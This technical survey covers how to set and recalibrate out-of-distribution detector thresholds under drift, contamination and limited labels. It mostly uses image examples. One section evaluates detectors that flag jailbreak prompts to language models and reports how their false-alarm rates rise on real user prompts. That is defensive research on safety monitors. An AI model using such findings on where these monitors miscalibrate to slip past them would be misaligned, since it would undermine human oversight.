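| None | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Mean falls by half a standard deviation | 12.6% | 19.7% | 24.7% |
| Mean falls by one standard deviation | 26.0% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| Spread grows 1.5-fold | 13.6% | 19.4% | 24.4% |
| Mean rises by half a standard deviation | 1.6% | 19.7% | 24.7% |

The larger spread does about as much damage as the half-deviation drop, but it doesn't change the average score, so anyone who monitors only the average would miss it.

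The same drop multiplies the false alarm rate by more when the target is stricter. A drop of one standard deviation raises the rate to 9.2% for a 1% target, about nine times the target, compared with about five times for a 5% target.

An upward shift makes the detector accept more ID inputs, so an operator who tracks only false alarms could think the detector has improved when it has become much worse. Suppose outliers had an average score of −2, also with a standard deviation of 1, so the detector missed 36% of them. A new camera then raises the scores of ID inputs by 0.5 and those of outliers by 2. The false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1.6%, but the missed detection rate rises to 95% and the AUROC drops from 92% to 64%.

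A change in the inputs can also raise their scores. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) scored ordinary and corrupted ImageNet photographs with a model that estimates how probable an image is. Using the logarithm of that probability as the score gave an AUROC of 25.8% for separating the two, which means that a randomly chosen corrupted photograph scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 74% of the time.

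### Measured drift in images and documents

Balachandran's training-set thresholds gave 19.4% false alarms instead of 10% across photographs, text and scanned documents. The average ranged from about 13% to 22% across the four families of networks. If scores were normally distributed, a drop of only 0.4 standard deviations would be enough to raise the rate from 10% to 19.4%. Adjusting the stored features to the true mean and spread of the new data closed about 75% of the gap. Estimating that adjustment from incoming data closed only about 38%.

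These figures measure the difference between training data and fresh data from the same collections, not the effect of a change such as a new camera. Balachandran rescaled the features using only the training data, and new data tend to look more spread out after such a fit, even when their source hasn't changed. The result is good evidence that a threshold can be badly wrong without any visible change in the inputs, but weaker evidence about how much real inputs drift over time.

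Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, tested per-category thresholds on images altered in four ways. They used 15 categories of industrial products and materials from the MVTec image collection and 12 from VisA. Each image's score was the negative distance between its features and a simple model of a few defect-free images. They set the thresholds on clean images, for a 20% target, before altering the test images.

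With four validation images, the threshold is the lowest of four scores, which should reject 20% of new defect-free images on average. With eight, it is the lowest of eight scores and should reject 11.1%. The measured false alarm rates were:

| Change to the test images | MVTec, 4 images | MVTec, 8 images | VisA, 4 images | VisA, 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight blur | 21.9% | 13.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
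| Brightness and contrast | 21.4% | 13.3% | 14.6% | 9.8% |
| Random noise | 34.1% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
| JPEG compression | 33.6% | 24.8% | 14.5% | 10.4% |

With four validation images, the rate on clean MVTec images was 21.2%, so blur and brightness made almost no difference, while noise and compression added more than 12 points. Doubling the number of validation images to eight lowered the rate under noise from 34.1% to 28.1%. But the rate under noise was 1.7 times what it should have been with four images and 2.5 times with eight.

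False alarm rates also varied widely across categories. Under noise, with four validation images, half of the 15 MVTec categories had rates of 21.5% or less, while the worst quarter had rates of about 48% or more. Setting a separate threshold for each category did not reduce this variation, because the noise affected some categories much more than others. Categories whose scores moved further generally had larger increases in false alarms, with rank correlations of 0.83 for noise and 0.88 for compression. Thai and Nguyen point out that some correlation is expected, since the false alarms come from the same scores.

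On VisA, the scores hardly changed, and the false alarm rates stayed below 20%. The rates may be low partly because Thai and Nguyen compared each validation image with the three or seven others, but each test image with all four or eight. This made the validation images look slightly more foreign than they should have, so the thresholds were more lenient. When Thai and Nguyen removed this difference for the clean MVTec images, the false alarm rate rose from 21.2% to 25.7%.

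Real changes in a factory can shift the scores and also make them worse at separating defective images from defect-free ones. *Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that compare each image with stored defect-free images, using four networks. Among changes such as new lighting or viewpoints that lowered the AUROC by at least 5 points, the average loss was 20 to 45 points, depending on the network. Replacing the stored images with 16 defect-free images from the new setup recovered a median of 93% to 99% of the loss.

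Cao and colleagues conclude that the networks' features still distinguished defects from normal parts, but that the stored images were out of date. They don't report false alarm rates for this test. A new threshold alone could bring the false alarm rate back to its target, but the designer would have to update the stored images to recover the lost AUROC, because changing the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

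### From curated prompts to real users

Detectors can also flag prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. Here the ID class is harmless prompts, and a false alarm is a harmless prompt that the detector flags. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on each of four language models. They set thresholds with a target of 5% false alarms, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured false alarms on 500 harmless prompts written by real users, from the ToxicChat collection.

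| Detector | What it examines | False alarm rates on ToxicChat, four models |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | Nearness to harmless and harmful reference prompts inside the model | 11.6–27.2% |
| Linear probe | The model's internal activations | 12.4–19.8% |
| GradSafe | Similarity to the gradients of known unsafe prompts | 7.8–30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | The model's hidden states | 2.6–9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | How unpredictable stretches of the text are | 12.2–17.4% |

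Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that with only 200 prompts, chance alone would rarely push a measured rate above about 9%, but 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that. On a second collection of real prompts, WildChat, 19 of the 20 exceeded 5%. The exception was HiddenDetect on the Mistral model, whose rate was below 5% on both collections.

They also checked several other explanations. Setting the MTK threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts gave fewer false alarms, so sample size wasn't the cause. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of an attack changed little. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts worked better on the other than the Dolly thresholds did, though not perfectly.

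For MTK and the linear probe, part of the error resembles the mistake of setting a threshold on training data. Both detectors used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so the Dolly validation prompts were unusually similar to those examples and the thresholds came out too strict. This can't explain all of the error, because windowed perplexity uses no such examples and still had at least twice as many false alarms as intended.

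The change is probably a mixture of new writing styles and new kinds of request. If "harmless" is a single class, both count as within-class shift, just as a change in the proportion of cats to dogs would in a class called "pet".

### Validation data from many cameras

A designer can prepare for some of these changes by collecting validation data from many cameras, sites or users. The number of cameras then matters more than the number of images, just as the number of videos mattered more than the number of frames.

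Thai and Nguyen calculate how many product categories a designer must check to be 95% confident that the average false alarm rate on a new category is below a given limit, without assumptions about how rates vary between categories. For a limit of 20%, the designer needs at least 14 categories, even if the detector raises no false alarms in any of them. A limit of 10% requires 29, and a limit of 5% requires 59. The same calculation applies to cameras if the designer can treat them as independent draws from the population of cameras the system will be used with.

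Thai and Nguyen had only three or four categories left for this check after using the others to build the threshold. Their method couldn't certify a usable threshold in any of 960 configurations. When they treated the 72 to 191 images in those categories as independent, the method certified one in 37% to 60% of cases, but that guarantee covers only new images from the same mix of categories. Even a guarantee based on 59 cameras would cover only the average over new cameras, so a particular new camera could still have a much higher rate.

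### Should the detector accept a shifted input at all?

The calculations above count every rejected input of a known class as a false alarm. Researchers disagree about whether that is right when the input looks unlike anything in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues would accept such inputs, like their blurry dog. They follow *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), which proposed adding shifted images of known classes to the ID side of the test. Detectors that had been nearly perfect on the usual benchmark did much worse on the new one. In the same paper, a score that used only low-level image statistics, which reflect style more than content, came close to perfect on the usual benchmark with handwritten digits as the known classes. A detector can evidently do well there by picking up differences between image collections, without recognising that the outliers show different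 objects.

The opposing view is that a detector should catch such inputs because nobody has checked the classifier on the population they come from. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* treats corrupted photographs of known classes as OOD, and its best detection score reached an AUROC of 72.3%. In *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images in several visual styles, images in a new style are OOD in one task but ID in another, where only images of new classes are OOD.

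Part of the disagreement is about what rejection is for. Rejecting foggy dogs prevents errors if fog makes the classifier call most of them "wolf", but it wastes a human's time if the classifier still labels them correctly. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on shifted images of known classes would settle many practical cases. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) takes this approach by counting only the correctly classified images that a detector rejects. It found that detectors couldn't reject a large share of images from unknown classes without also rejecting a large share of correctly classified corrupted images. For these detectors, at least, a better threshold can't satisfy both definitions, because the scores of the two kinds of image overlap.

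Full-spectrum tests are still used, for instance in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), but their FPR95 is a poor guide to how a threshold set before the shift will perform. If the benchmark sets its threshold to accept 95% of clean and shifted ID images together, the overall acceptance rate is 95% by construction. With equal numbers of both, the detector could accept every clean image and only 90% of the shifted ones. A threshold set on clean images alone might accept far fewer of the shifted images.

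A new camera changes the images of unknown objects as well as known ones. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) therefore applies the same 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to both ID and OOD images. This is closer to the effect of a fogged lens than a test that alters only the known classes.

### Weighting the validation scores

If the designer knows how the inputs have changed, they can give more weight to validation examples that resemble the new inputs. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced this method for prediction sets in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), but it also works within a class.

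Let p_c(x) be the old density of inputs in class c and q_c(x) the new one. The weight of an input is the density ratio:

w(x) = q_c(x) / p_c(x)

An input that has become four times as common within its class has a weight of 4. To test a new input x against class c:

1. Compute W = w(x) + the total weight of the validation examples of class c.
2. Set the threshold to the lowest validation score v for which w(x) + the total weight of examples with scores ≤ v is more than αW.
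3. If w(x) alone is more than αW, accept every score.

With equal weights, this gives the corrected quantile. The proof adapts the rank argument. If we know the n + 1 inputs but not which one is new, the probability that a particular input is the new one is proportional to its weight. So if the lowest-scoring inputs together hold at most a share α of the weight, the new input is among them with probability at most α.

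Suppose 800 of 1,000 validation images of dogs were taken by day and 200 by night, and the old threshold rejects 2% of the day images and 17% of the night images, or 5% overall. If 80% of the new images are taken at night, the false alarm rate rises to 14%. The weights are 0.25 for day images and 4 for night images, so 14% of the total weight lies below the old threshold. The method lowers the threshold until about 5% of the weight lies below it.

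This works because the validation set contained both day and night images. If every dog in the validation set had been photographed by day, night images would have a density of zero in the old data and an infinite density ratio. Step 3 would then accept every night image, so the guarantee on false alarms would hold, but the detector would miss every out-of-distribution image taken at night.

The method becomes unreliable well before the overlap disappears, because a few examples end up with most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

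n_eff = (Σ_i w(x_i))² / Σ_i w(x_i)²

In the example with dogs, the effective sample size is about 308 instead of 1,000. If a normally distributed feature shifts by one standard deviation, the effective size of a sample of 1,000 falls to roughly 370. A shift of two standard deviations reduces it to about 18. Small shifts in many features also add up. A shift of half a standard deviation in each of 20 independent features leaves about seven, and neural networks often have hundreds of features.

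In practice, the designer must also estimate the density ratio. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into ratios. If the new inputs include outliers, the classifier learns that such inputs are common in the new data and rare in the old, so they get high weights. A high w(x) makes the test for x more lenient, so the correction can make the detector accept the outliers it was supposed to reject.

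It is safer to base the weights on known circumstances, such as when an image was taken. If timestamps separate day images from night images, and the images within each group haven't changed, the designer needs only the proportions of day and night images among ID inputs. But outliers can distort estimates of these proportions, just as they distort estimates of class proportions under label shift.

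### A limit when the drift is unknown

Density-ratio weights correct for a change that the designer can describe. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ask what still holds when nobody can. The designer chooses a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each validation example before looking at the data, for example by giving recent examples more weight, and the new input gets a weight of 1. The threshold again comes from the weighted quantile. For independent data and a score fixed in advance, their result gives:

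P(reject a new ID input) ≤ α + 2 Σ_i w_i TV_i / (1 + Σ_j w_j)

Here TV_i is the total variation distance between the score distribution of example i and that of the new input. The general version also covers dependent data. When all the validation images come from one old population, this bound is looser than the simpler limit of α + TV by up to a factor of two. It is useful when the validation data were collected over time and older examples have drifted further.

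Suppose a designer has one validation image from each of the last 1,000 days, and the total variation distance grows by 0.01 percentage points per day. With equal weights, the average image is about 500 days old, and a 5% target gives a limit of about 15%. If each image instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the one taken a day later, the weighted average age is about 100 days, and the limit falls to about 7%. The threshold also becomes noisier, because the effective sample size drops from 1,000 to about 200.

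The result holds for any weights fixed in advance, and a poor choice only weakens the limit. It also shows that if a small drift breaks exchangeability, the guarantee weakens only slightly. But the designer can't calculate the limit without knowing how far the scores have moved, and measuring that requires data from after the change, not just the validation data. Deng therefore advises considering recalibration after any change to the camera, lighting, tooling, material or production process, using a sample that represents the new conditions.

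## Can the thresholds be recalibrated after deployment?

The inputs that the detector already receives are the most convenient sample of the new conditions. A designer could recompute the thresholds from recent scores every week without labelling anything, but those scores would include the scores of outliers that the detector is supposed to catch.

### The quantile of a contaminated stream

Suppose 1,000 of the last 10,000 inputs are OOD, and all of them score lower than every ID input. A threshold that rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of these 10,000 inputs then rejects 500 OOD inputs and no ID inputs. It accepts the other 500 OOD inputs.

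The right threshold would reject all 1,000 outliers and 5% of the 9,000 ID inputs, a total of 1,450 inputs, or 14.5% of the stream. But if the designer always rejected the lowest-scoring 14.5%, the detector would reject 14.5% of ID inputs in a week without outliers, instead of 5%.

In general, let π be the share of outliers in the stream and D the share of them that score below the threshold. A threshold that rejects a share α of the stream has a false alarm rate of:

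(α − πD) / (1 − π)

The false-alarm rate on ID inputs is below α whenever the detector rejects outliers more often than it rejects ID inputs. In the worst case, D = 0, every outlier scores above the threshold, and the rate is still only 5.6% for α = 5% and π = 10%. Contamination therefore causes mainly missed outliers rather than false alarms.

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* proves a similar result for p-values. If outliers tend to score lower than ID data, including them in the calibration set can only raise the p-value of a new input. This result can fail if the outliers score high, or if they are also in the data used to train the score.

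Contaminated calibration data can greatly reduce detection. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* reports tests with CIFAR-10 as ID data, six sets of OOD images and a target false alarm rate of 1%. When 5% of the calibration data were outliers, the actual rate was 0.4%, and a threshold set on clean data would have caught almost twice as many outliers.

Deleting the most suspicious calibration images causes too many false alarms. When the experimenters removed the lowest-scoring 5%, they also removed genuine ID images, and the false alarm rate rose to 3.6%. They did better by having a person label the 50 lowest-scoring images and removing only the confirmed outliers, which gave a 0.8% false alarm rate and recovered most of the lost detection. Labeling a random sample of 50 images instead gave a detector that rejected nothing, because 50 scores are too few to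 set a threshold for a 1% target.

A designer could apply the same procedure to a window of recent inputs, so that the threshold reflects current ID scores. Per-class thresholds would require separate labels for each predicted class.

### When drift and outliers look the same

Without labels, even unlimited data may not be enough to tell whether ID scores have fallen or outliers have arrived. In a preprint, Balachandran uses this ambiguity to prove a limit on detection, by comparing two situations that produce the same stream of scores.

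Take α = 5%, π = 10% and 10,000 inputs, and let t₀ be the threshold that rejected 5% of the original ID population.

- **Contamination:** 9,000 inputs are ID and have the same score distribution as before, so 450 of them fall below t₀. The other 1,000 are outliers, whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the 450.
- **Drift:** All 10,000 inputs are ID, but their scores have changed, and 1,450 of them now fall below t₀.

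The scores and the old validation scores each have the same distribution in both cases, so any rule that uses only these data must treat the two cases alike.

If the rule keeps false alarms at or below 5% under drift, it can reject at most 500 of the 10,000 inputs. Under contamination, outliers and ID inputs are mixed in the same proportions at every score below t₀, so rejecting the lowest 500 of the 1,450 inputs there catches only 500/1,450, or 34%, of the outliers. A designer with labels could use t₀, which would catch all 1,000 outliers and reject 5% of the ID inputs.

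The same argument gives the general limit on the detection rate in this hard case:

α / (π + α(1 − π))

The limit is 0.69 for α = 10% and π = 5%, and 0.34 for α = 5% and π = 10%. With enough data, the plain α-quantile of the stream reaches the limit.

The theorem applies only when outliers resemble low-scoring ID inputs and the designer wants protection against any drift that could produce the same stream. A designer who can rule out such drift, or who knows a region where outliers never fall, can do better, but can't confirm either assumption from the unlabelled scores.

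### A quantile with a correction for outliers

Balachandran also proposes a method that recalibrates without labels and still limits false alarms. With the sign of the scores reversed to match the convention here, it works as follows:

1. Compute a p-value for each recent input against the old validation scores. With no drift and no outliers, about half of the p-values exceed 0.5.
2. Estimate the outlier share from the shortfall. If only 46% exceed 0.5, the estimate is 1 − 0.46/0.5 = 8%. Add a margin for sampling error to get an upper estimate, π_up.
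3. Set the threshold to reject a share α(1 − π_up) of the recent inputs, minus another sampling margin.

In the worst case, every rejected input is ID. Rejected inputs make up at most α(1 − π_up) of the stream and ID inputs make up 1 − π, so the false alarm rate is at most α(1 − π_up)/(1 − π). This bound is no greater than α if π_up is at least π.

This correction goes in the opposite direction from the opening example. With α = 5% and a correct estimate of 10% outliers, the method rejects at most 4.5% of the stream, although 14.5% would be ideal if all outliers scored lowest. The lower rejection rate guards against the case where outliers score high, in which the plain quantile would give up to 5.6% false alarms.

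Drift that lowers ID scores makes more p-values small, so the method counts some drifted ID inputs as outliers. This raises π_up and makes the threshold more lenient, which does not add false alarms. Outliers with p-values above 0.5 have the opposite effect. The guarantee holds only if the effect of drift is at least as large as the effect of these outliers, and nobody can check this without labels. A designer can avoid estimating π by fixing an upper limit on it in advance, but the guarantee then fails if the real share of outliers is higher.

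Balachandran tested the corrected method with a 10% false-alarm target on 1,695 simulated streams with at most 10% outliers. On these streams, thresholds set on training data had given at least 12% false alarms. The corrected method's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2%, less than half the target, and never exceeded 7.5%, so it passed the test of at most 11% on every stream. Its median detection rate was 67% of what a threshold set on fresh, labelled ID data achieved.

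Balachandran notes that this is close to the theoretical limit of 69% for 5% outliers. This is little evidence of how good the method is, because the limit applies to outliers that look like low-scoring ID data, and most benchmark outliers are easier to detect. The sampling margins cause part of the loss. Without the margin on the outlier share, the method kept 71% of the attainable detection.

Those margins make the method hard to use for each predicted class separately. With 4,000 recent inputs and the margins set for 95% confidence, the margin in step 3 is about 2.2 percentage points, a large part of a 5% target. With 400 inputs it is about 7 points, which exceeds the target, so the detector can't reject anything. A class needs more than 900 recent inputs predicted as that class before the method can reject any of them.

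### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Other detectors use unlabelled inputs to update the score itself. For example, *OODD* (2025) keeps a store of likely outliers from the test stream and compares new inputs with them. This can help if the stored inputs really are outliers.

Balachandran studied a simplified detector that adds a fixed share of every batch to its store of suspected outliers. If a batch contains no outliers, the detector adds in-distribution (ID) inputs instead. Other ID inputs that resemble them then look more like outliers, and the detector becomes more likely to add those too.

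Let r be the share of ID inputs in the store. In the experiments, the share of new additions that were ID was close to a straight line, a + br. The store settles where the two shares are equal:

r = a + br, or r = a / (1 − b)

When 1% of the stream was OOD, a was 0.94 and b was 0.03, so the formula predicts that 97% of the stored "outliers" will be ID. When half of the stream was OOD, a was 0.02 and b was 0.90, which gives 20%. When outliers are rare, the collapse therefore comes mainly from the fixed quota, which forces the detector to add ID inputs even to a clean store. The feedback from past mistakes matters more when outliers are common.

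When outliers made up at most 10% of the stream and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored samples were in-distribution, and the AUROC fell by an average of 16 percentage points. It fell by 11 points when the experiment was repeated with new random seeds.

Balachandran's remedy is to decide what to add to the store by comparing inputs with a fixed set of ID data, never with the store's contents. This kept the ID share of the store at or below about 11% in the main experiments. Even then, the detector caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer outliers than one that didn't use the store and applied its whole false alarm allowance to the original score.

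Recalibrating a threshold only on accepted inputs can make the detector reject more and more normal inputs. Suppose a designer recomputes the 5% quantile every month from the inputs that the detector accepted the month before. Even with no drift and no outliers, each update cuts off another 5% of the remaining inputs. The false alarm rate is 5% in the first month, 9.75% in the second and 40% in the tenth.

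### Correcting the threshold after each label

Labels remove the ambiguity between drift and contamination. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use them to adjust prediction sets one input at a time. To apply their method to a detector, let a_t be the level at which the detector takes the quantile of the validation scores at step t. After each ID input, the designer updates it:

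a_{t+1} = a_t + η(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the detector wrongly rejected the input and 0 if it accepted the input, and η is the step size. Outliers cause no update.

With α = 5% and η = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points and a correct acceptance raises it by 0.025 percentage points. These changes cancel out at one false alarm for every 19 correct acceptances, a false alarm rate of 5%.

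The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If a_t falls below zero, the detector accepts everything, so there are no more false alarms and the level rises again. If it exceeds one, the detector rejects everything and the level falls. It therefore stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up T updates gives:

|average of err_t − α| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + η) / (ηT)

If a₁ starts at 5%, the right-hand side is 191/T. After 1,000 labelled ID inputs, the average false alarm rate is within 19 percentage points of the target, and after 10,000 it is within 1.9 points. These are worst-case limits, and the actual rate usually gets that close sooner.

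Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility with a 90% coverage target. During the 2008 financial crisis, the coverage of prediction sets with a fixed level fell far below the target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the coverage of the adaptive sets stayed near it.

The guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate over time, not the rate for any particular input or day. A week with 30% false alarms can be followed by several weeks with almost none. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed outliers, and a detector that has just raised many false alarms may then accept every input. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods and doesn't require the designer to know how fast the data change, but it assumes the score distribution is reasonably smooth.

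A designer can update the threshold separately for each predicted class. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) also allows overlapping groups, as long as the input alone determines which groups it belongs to. Groups can therefore be defined by predicted class but not by true class. If a new camera makes the classifier label many cats "dog", the threshold for "dog" adapts to the new mixture, but the detector may still reject far too many cats.

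With the any-class rule, the designer can protect true classes by giving each class test its own level. The designer updates the level for cats only when a person confirms that an input is a cat. The error is 1 if the cat failed the test for cats and 0 otherwise. The same bound then limits the long-run false alarm rate for cats, even if their appearance changes, but T counts only labelled cats. If cats make up 1% of 100,000 labelled ID inputs, T is 1,000 and the bound is still 19 percentage points.

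### When people see only the rejected inputs

In many systems, people check only the rejected inputs, so every labeled ID input is a false alarm. If the designer used these labels in the update above, the level would keep falling until the detector accepted everything.

Random audits of accepted inputs correct this bias. If a person checks each accepted input with probability p, each one checked stands for 1/p accepted inputs. Suppose the detector rejects 450 of 9,000 ID inputs and 800 of 1,000 outliers, and people check all rejected inputs and 20% of the accepted ones. On average, they see 1,710 accepted ID inputs and 40 accepted outliers. The estimated rates are:

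| Labels used | False alarm rate | Missed detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected inputs only | 100% | 0% |
| Rejected and audited inputs, counted equally | 20.8% | 4.8% |
| Rejected and audited inputs, with each audited input counted five times | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| True rates | 5.0% | 20.0% |

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses such audits to control missed detections. Its system sends an expert all rejected inputs and a random 20% of accepted ones. For each possible threshold, it estimates the missed detection rate and adds a safety margin that holds at all times and for all thresholds. It then uses the lowest threshold for which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%. The system does not limit the false alarm rate, so if the score is poor, the expert has to check many ordinary inputs.

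The system sends every input to the expert until it finds a usable threshold. In simulations, this took about 1,770 inputs when 20% were OOD and about 14,170 when 2.5% were. Both figures correspond to about 354 outliers, so the wait depends on how many outliers arrive. If ten predicted classes each had their own threshold and received equal shares of the outliers, the wait at 2.5% would be about 142,000 inputs. These times are optimistic because the simulations used a smaller safety margin than the one used in the proof.

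The guarantee assumes that the outliers keep the same distribution. Changes in in-distribution inputs don't affect it, since the missed detection rate depends only on outliers. If new outliers are harder to detect, the missed detection rate can exceed its limit until the system has seen enough of them. Vishwakarma and colleagues use only recent outliers to shorten this period, but a short window requires a wider safety margin.

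Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, also retrain the score on the labelled outliers. When they switched the outliers from photographs of scenes to CIFAR-100 images, the retrained score initially missed more of them than a fixed score did, because it had been fitted to scenes. It recovered quickly and then accepted more ID inputs than the fixed score at the same limit on missed detections. Their proof requires each threshold to use only labels collected after the current score was trained, but their experiments reused older labels. The experiments also didn't test changes such as noise or lower resolution.

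Some methods work with less feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) proves a long-run guarantee for arbitrary data when the true label is revealed only if the prediction set contains it. However, the method needs feedback after every input on whether the set contained the true label. *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback* (Wang and Qiao, 2024) sets a threshold for each class when the only feedback is whether the label the system chose was correct. It uses an unbiased estimate to make up for the missing labels, but assumes that the data distribution stays the same.

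Audit labels can also provide a new validation set for each true class. Rejected ID inputs get a weight of 1, audited ones get a weight of 1/p, and the threshold is a weighted quantile of their scores. Unlike density-ratio weights, these weights are known exactly because the designer chose p.

### How many labels does an audit need?

Suppose the false alarm rate for cats should be 5%, and the designer wants to notice if it rises to 10%. A person labels a random sample of recent inputs, and the designer counts how many of the sampled cats the detector rejected.

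With 169 cats, the designer can raise a warning if the detector rejected 14 or more. If the true rate is still 5%, the chance of a false warning is 4.5%:

P(Binomial(169, 0.05) ≥ 14) ≈ 4.5%

If the rate has risen to 10%, the chance of a warning is 81%. To raise that chance to 90% while keeping false warnings below 5%, the audit needs 233 cats and a warning threshold of 18 rejections. Detecting a smaller rise, from 5% to 6%, with the same reliability takes about 4,400 cats.

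Even if nothing had changed, more than a third of ten-class audits done this way would produce at least one false warning. Keeping the chance of any false warning below 5% takes about 400 labelled inputs per class.

Random audits require many labels when a class is rare. If cats are 1% of the inputs, a random sample has to contain about 23,300 inputs to include 233 cats. An audit can use fewer labels by sampling predicted cats more heavily, keeping a smaller random sample of all other predictions, and weighting each label by one over its probability of selection. Without the other predictions, the audit would leave out misclassified cats, which the detector is most likely to reject.

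A system that sends every rejected input to a person needs fewer extra labels. Suppose 300 cats arrive and the detector rejects 30 of them. People label those 30 anyway, so the audit only has to estimate how many cats the detector accepted. Checking one in five accepted inputs finds about 54 of the 270 accepted cats. The estimated total number of cats is typically off by about 12%, which is small compared with a doubling of the false alarm rate.
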